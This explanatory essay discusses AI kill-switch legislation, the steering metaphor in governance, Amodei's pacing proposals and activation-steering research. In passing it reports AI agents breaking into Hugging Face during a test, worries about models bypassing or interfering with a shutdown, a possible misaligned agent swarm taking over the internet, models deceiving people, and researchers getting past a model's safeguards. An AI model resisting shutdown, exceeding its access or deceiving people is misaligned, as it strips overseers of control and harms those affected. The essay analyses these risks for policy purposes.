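The power to shut down a model is also power over the company that sells it. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic hard to remove safeguards from its contract. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, one official would decide whether an incident had occurred, order the shutdown and hear the company's first appeal. A company might give in on an unrelated matter to avoid such an order, and nobody outside would know. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would pull the trigger and when that would be justified.

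Lieu answers that the government already acts without such a law and does it badly, as in June. A statute with defined triggers, a report to Congress and a right of appeal would improve on an unpublished directive. However, the bill wouldn't repeal any export controls, so a government that couldn't meet the bill's conditions could still try the method it used in June.

A kill switch can also create a security risk, because an attacker who took over the shutdown controls of a widely used model could disrupt everyone who relied on it. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandated kill switch would itself create danger, though the title is overstated. Designers can reduce the risk of a takeover by requiring two people to authorise a shutdown, which makes shutdown somewhat slower.

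Any shutdown, even a justified one, is more disruptive when people depend on the system. Fable 5 had been public for three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few businesses could have built much on it. If hospitals had used it for a year to schedule operations, 19 days without it would have been far more disruptive, and officials might have hesitated to act. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems, but a backup is only useful if the hospital has tried running on it.

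Open-weight models are a harder problem. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes Lieu on the bill's urgency, and he refers to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models", which their developers run themselves. The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar means, and publishing weights for download may not count. The department must consider how developers release their weights when it revises the definitions, so it could extend the bill to publishers. But changing the definitions would not recall copies that people have already downloaded. If an order reached 99% of 10,000 downloaded copies, 100 would remain.

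This limits what a kill-switch law can achieve but doesn't make it useless, since most people may use a model through its developer's own service. The danger is that officials or the public will assume the law covers more than it does. Newsom worried about false assurance in 2024. DW reported concerns that models might learn to bypass a kill switch, and noted that the bill would still rely on private companies' cooperation.

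The bill makes interference with a shutdown one of the grounds for an emergency order. But the order would direct the company to use the same capability that the model had interfered with, which is little help if the interference succeeded. The department would then need another company, such as a cloud provider, to stop the model, and the bill gives it no clear authority to order that. California's recommendation that developers demonstrate their ability to shut a model down would at least expose a switch that fails under ordinary conditions.

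## Steering as a model for governing and designing AI

Steering repeatedly corrects a system's direction while it keeps running, whereas a kill switch stops it. People talk about steering a society, the development of AI or a single AI model, and all these uses come from steering ships.

### The steersman

Norbert Wiener took the name "cybernetics" from *kybernetes*, the Greek for "steersman". documenta's *cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and machine* quotes his reasons. He wanted to recognise James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors, devices that keep an engine running at a steady speed. The word "governor" comes from a Latin corruption of *kybernetes*. He also considered ships' steering engines one of the earliest and best-developed forms of feedback.

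In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) described a ship's steam-powered steering engine. The wheel sets the angle that the tiller should reach, and a linkage keeps steam valves open to push the tiller round until it gets there. If friction holds the tiller back, the valves open further and the engine pushes harder. But if the response is late and too strong, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots even further the other way, and the mechanism eventually breaks down. Wiener and his colleague Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people had the same trouble. Rosenblueth told them about purpose tremor, in which a patient who reaches for something like a pencil swings past it uncontrollably.

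The steersman was a political image long before it was an engineering one. Tangherlini (2008) notes in *A brief etymology of cybernetics* that Plato used *kybernetes* ("steersman") in connection with governance. The American Society for Cybernetics traces the French word *cybernétique* to the physicist André-Marie Ampère, who coined it in about 1834 for a proposed science of government. When political scientists took up cybernetics in the 1960s, they were returning to a metaphor from their own field, to which cybernetics had added a theory of feedback.

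### Steering a state

In *The Nerves of Government* (1963), the political scientist Karl Deutsch suggested treating government less as a problem of power and more as a problem of steering. He borrowed four quantities from control engineering: load (how fast the situation changes), lag (how long a government takes to respond), gain (how strongly it responds) and lead (how far ahead it predicts). A government with a long lag and a high gain could overshoot, as Wiener's rudder did. In *An Analysis of Congressional Process*, Powell (1985) points out that Deutsch also wanted governments to be able to invent fundamentally new policies for new conditions, which no steering engine can do.

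German scholars took the idea furthest. Mayntz, in *Steering*, recalls that *Steuerung* entered German social science in the 1960s as a translation of "control", during what she calls a "planning euphoria". The model had four parts: someone who steers (usually the state), instruments (mainly law), a goal, and a group of people to be steered. Many reforms of that period failed. Planners had poor information or misunderstood what caused the problem. Officials carried out policies badly, which early theorists overlooked because they took implementation for granted. The people being steered, unlike a rudder, also resisted.

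The model left out the things that went wrong, but that mistake evidently didn't depend on the steering metaphor. American reforms failed for similar reasons, and Mayntz says that scholars there hardly used the word "steering".

In the United States, steering became a slogan in the 1990s. David Osborne and Ted Gaebler argued in *Reinventing Government* (1992) that governments should steer rather than row, deciding which services people need and often letting others provide them. The public administration scholars Robert and Janet Denhardt replied that officials in a rush to steer might forget that citizens own the boat.

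The slogan that governments should steer rather than row fits AI in one respect, because companies build the models and governments write the rules. But rowers face backwards and rely on the person steering to see ahead, whereas AI companies usually know more than officials about what their next model will do. A government that wants to steer therefore has to get much of its information from the companies.

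### Brakes, guardrails and pace

The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, describes its mission as steering transformative technology towards benefiting life. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the metaphor in *The Urgency of Interpretability* to argue that halting AI development was impossible, writing, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." By steering he meant choosing the order in which people build things, what they use them for and how they introduce them.

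By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow the bus down as well as steer it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. Second, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

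He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

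Two days after the essay appeared, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies were backing the call.

In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that "we need to not only steer in the right direction, but also slow down". He changed his mind because of events, and the new imagery came with the new policy, so in this case the metaphor seems to have followed the policy.

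The November essay outlines five principles for legislation. The first three would gather information by requiring companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The other two would limit speed, one to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement and one to pace frontier development as a whole. None directly sets a company's direction, so despite the talk of steering, the proposals resemble the governor on a steam engine, which regulates its speed, more than a ship's wheel.

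Related metaphors suggest different kinds of control. A brake reduces speed whatever the direction, but somebody has to apply it. A guardrail works even if the driver is asleep, but only within limits. US engineers crash-test ordinary highway guardrails with a pickup truck weighing about 2,270 kg, at 100 km/h and an angle of 25 degrees, and a loaded lorry might go straight through. AI companies use the word "guardrails" for filters and training meant to stop a model from giving dangerous answers. These have limits too, and people deliberately search for them, which drivers don't do with highway guardrails. Amazon's researchers did so and found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.

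Enforcing a speed limit on AI progress would require measuring its speed, and there is no agreed unit for that. Amodei's definition of pacing partly avoids the problem. He means that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm that they have. This works more like a checkpoint than a speed limit, because evaluators don't need to measure how fast a company is moving to check whether it finished its safety work before continuing.

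### Activation steering

Anthropic's stated purpose is to build AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable and safe". A model's steerability is how reliably people can shift its behaviour in a direction they choose, usually with written instructions (prompts) or further training. Activation steering instead changes the numbers inside the model while it runs.

A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, uses 2,304 numbers for each. Suppose an engineer wants the model to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge. The engineer runs it on some texts that mention the bridge and some that don't, averages the numbers at one layer for each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction, v. From then on, the software adds a multiple of v at that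 layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original internal state, h′ is the steered state, and α sets the strength. In an example with two numbers, if the bridge texts average (3, 1) and the other texts average (1, 1), v is (2, 0). With α = 1.5, a state of (0.5, 2) becomes (3.5, 2). A negative α pushes the model away from the subject.

In this basic form, activation steering lacks the feedback that a helmsman uses to keep a ship on course. It does not measure how far the answer is from what the engineer wanted, and it applies the same push to every token whether or not one is needed.

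Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared the constant push with what a prompt does to the same internal numbers. When they prompted a model to flatter the user, the numbers changed a great deal at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They therefore trained a small add-on, λ, that reads the current state and sets the size of the push:

h′ = h + α · λ(h) · v

This is closer to what a helmsman does, because the push depends on the model's state. However, the add-on learns to imitate successful prompts and still doesn't compare the answer with a goal.

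### Steering compared with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of getting two Gemma models to work 500 concepts into their answers to ordinary requests. Another model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the request and reading fluently. A zero on any of them made the overall score zero. Prompting averaged 0.894 and the basic method described above averaged 0.239. Sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labelled examples, averaged 0.165, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform simple baselines. In *AxBench*, stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the request.

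The same directions were very good at detecting whether a text contained a concept, so they were more useful for detecting concepts than for steering. Prompting also scored higher on the larger of the two models, at about 1.07, while the basic method's score hardly changed.

Steering can have severe side effects. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering brought out personality traits at least as well as prompting did, but its overall coherence score was 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. In *SteeringSafety* (2025), Siu, Crispino and colleagues found that steering one behaviour often shifted others. Attempts to reduce hallucination also moved models' political views, by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. These are the extremes, but a developer who tested only for hallucination would have missed them.

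A product also has to work when people phrase things in unexpected ways. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) set the steering strength once, then tested three things: whether the method controlled the model, whether the model kept its other abilities, and whether the control survived changes to the prompt. On a task about refusing requests, all eight combinations of model and method failed the first test.

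One of the changes put the questions into Base64, a code that turns text into letters, digits and symbols. In one Llama model, this cut the average probability of the desired answer from 0.77 to 0.51. That drop probably overstates how fragile steering is, because a small model may be unable to read Base64 at all. The robustness score compares the steered model only with itself, so it can't distinguish a failure of steering from a failure to read the question.

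Researchers disagree about whether newer steering methods have caught up with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, agree that it scores higher there, but they also measured effects on mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and resistance to misuse. Among the 23 methods they compared, no activation steering method beat prompting at getting the intended concept into the answers without causing more side effects overall.

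In one comparison on the smaller Gemma model, Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the concept score by 1.31 points, while prompting raised it by 0.96. But their method also lowered relevance more, by 0.48 points compared with 0.11 for prompting. For most methods, relevance fell more when the questions weren't in English.

All of these tests used small models, several of them years old, so the results may not hold for the strongest current ones. The scores also don't capture one advantage of activation steering, which is that an engineer can turn α up or down smoothly. There is no equally precise way to make a prompt 10% stronger. However, activation steering requires access to the model's internals, which most customers of AI companies don't have.

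The name "steering" doesn't seem to have misled the engineers, who can see the formula and have been measuring the side effects. But a customer who reads that a model is "steerable" might reasonably expect finer control than these methods provide.

### One helm and an agreed destination

On a ship, one person steers toward a destination that somebody has chosen. Amodei's bus is the same, but AI development has many drivers. If the leading company is six months ahead of its closest rival and halves its speed, the rival catches up after a year and takes the lead, and the frontier then advances at full speed again. Amodei's second and third steps are meant to address this by bringing other companies and governments into the agreement.

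Several parties can also steer the same model. Its developer trains it, a business adds instructions for its own customers, and a user makes a request that may conflict with both. Making the model more responsive to one of them can make it less responsive to the others.

The destination is harder to agree on. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, but he also asks democratic governments to coordinate with them on safety. The two sides might agree to avoid a catastrophe, but they clearly don't agree on who should be ahead. Mayntz criticizes steering theory more broadly for assuming that governments act in the public interest and paying little attention to who benefits or how citizens help choose the goal. This criticism applies more strongly when the person describing the right direction runs a company that sells AI. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse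 Anthropic of trying to shape regulation to suit itself, and argues that slowing down would give the public more time to deliberate.

### Late corrections

Steering also assumes that corrections arrive in time and are about the right size. A simple equation shows how these two conditions depend on each other:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k · x(t−d)

Here x is the distance off course, k is the strength of the correction, and d is the age of the steersman's information, in steps. Suppose a ship has been 10 units off course for some time when the steersman starts to correct with k = 0.8.

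| Delay | Stable if k is below | Result with k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 units off after one step, 0.4 after two |
| One step | 1 | Swings 7.6 units to the other side, then 5.5 back, and gradually settles |
| Two steps | About 0.62 | Swings 15.6 units to the other side, then 21.5 back, and keeps getting worse |

The same correction that works almost perfectly with fresh information is disastrous when the information is two steps old, so a steersman who reacts slowly has to make smaller corrections.

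But gentleness is only safe if the problem isn't growing by itself. Suppose the error multiplies by g at every step, and the information is one step old:

x(t+1) = g · x(t) − k · x(t−1)

For g above 1, the ship now returns to its course only if k is between g − 1 and 1. If the error grows by 50% each step, any k between 0.5 and 1 works. If it doubles each step, no k works, because a correction strong enough to offset the growth also causes growing swings.

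This gives a better argument for pacing than the image of a brake does. If slowing development made the error take two steps to double instead of one, it would grow by about 41% a step, and any k between 0.41 and 1 would bring it under control without the steersman becoming any quicker or wiser. Amodei makes a similar point about speed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* when he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

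Nobody can measure k or g for AI policy, so the numbers only illustrate the problem, but long delays do happen. The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, for example, will start more than six years after the European Commission proposed the law. Governments can also act quickly and too strongly, as the US government arguably did with its June directive on Fable 5.

### Collingridge's dilemma

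In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem the equation leaves out. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. In terms of the equation, the harm shows up after a long delay, and the largest possible correction shrinks over time.

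Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026 is partly an answer to this dilemma. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were so weak that studying them to learn about the dangers would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could now make good use of extra time.

If Amodei is right, there is a period when people know enough to steer and can still do so. But by his own account, AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, so waiting has left them far more dependent on it than they were in 2023. Opponents of slowing down can also repeat his argument every year by saying that the next generation of models will be more informative.

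Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily reverse and to look for mistakes early. He called this property corrigibility, the word AI theorists later adopted for agents that accept correction. By that standard, a company can more easily reverse a decision to offer a model only through its own service than a decision to publish the weights.

### The case for steering

This advice is also a good defence of the steering metaphor. A switch has two positions and suits a recognised emergency, but many AI problems are less clear-cut. If a hiring tool begins to favour one group slightly, its owner may need to adjust it, check the results and adjust it again. An order to switch it off would not improve the next version. Steering also allows for the first correction being wrong.

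If people take the steering metaphor seriously, somebody has to measure the result of a decision, compare it with a stated goal and revisit the decision before the error grows too large. President Trump's memorandum already provides for part of this by requiring the Pentagon to review its directive on autonomous weapons every year, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require annual updates to its definitions. A yearly review may still be too slow for AI, and a fixed date doesn't guarantee that anyone will have useful information by then.

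Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide that information sooner, since they would see a company's training process as well as its finished models. They would report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its commitments. This would amount to steering only if someone with the power to change the company's course acted on their reports.
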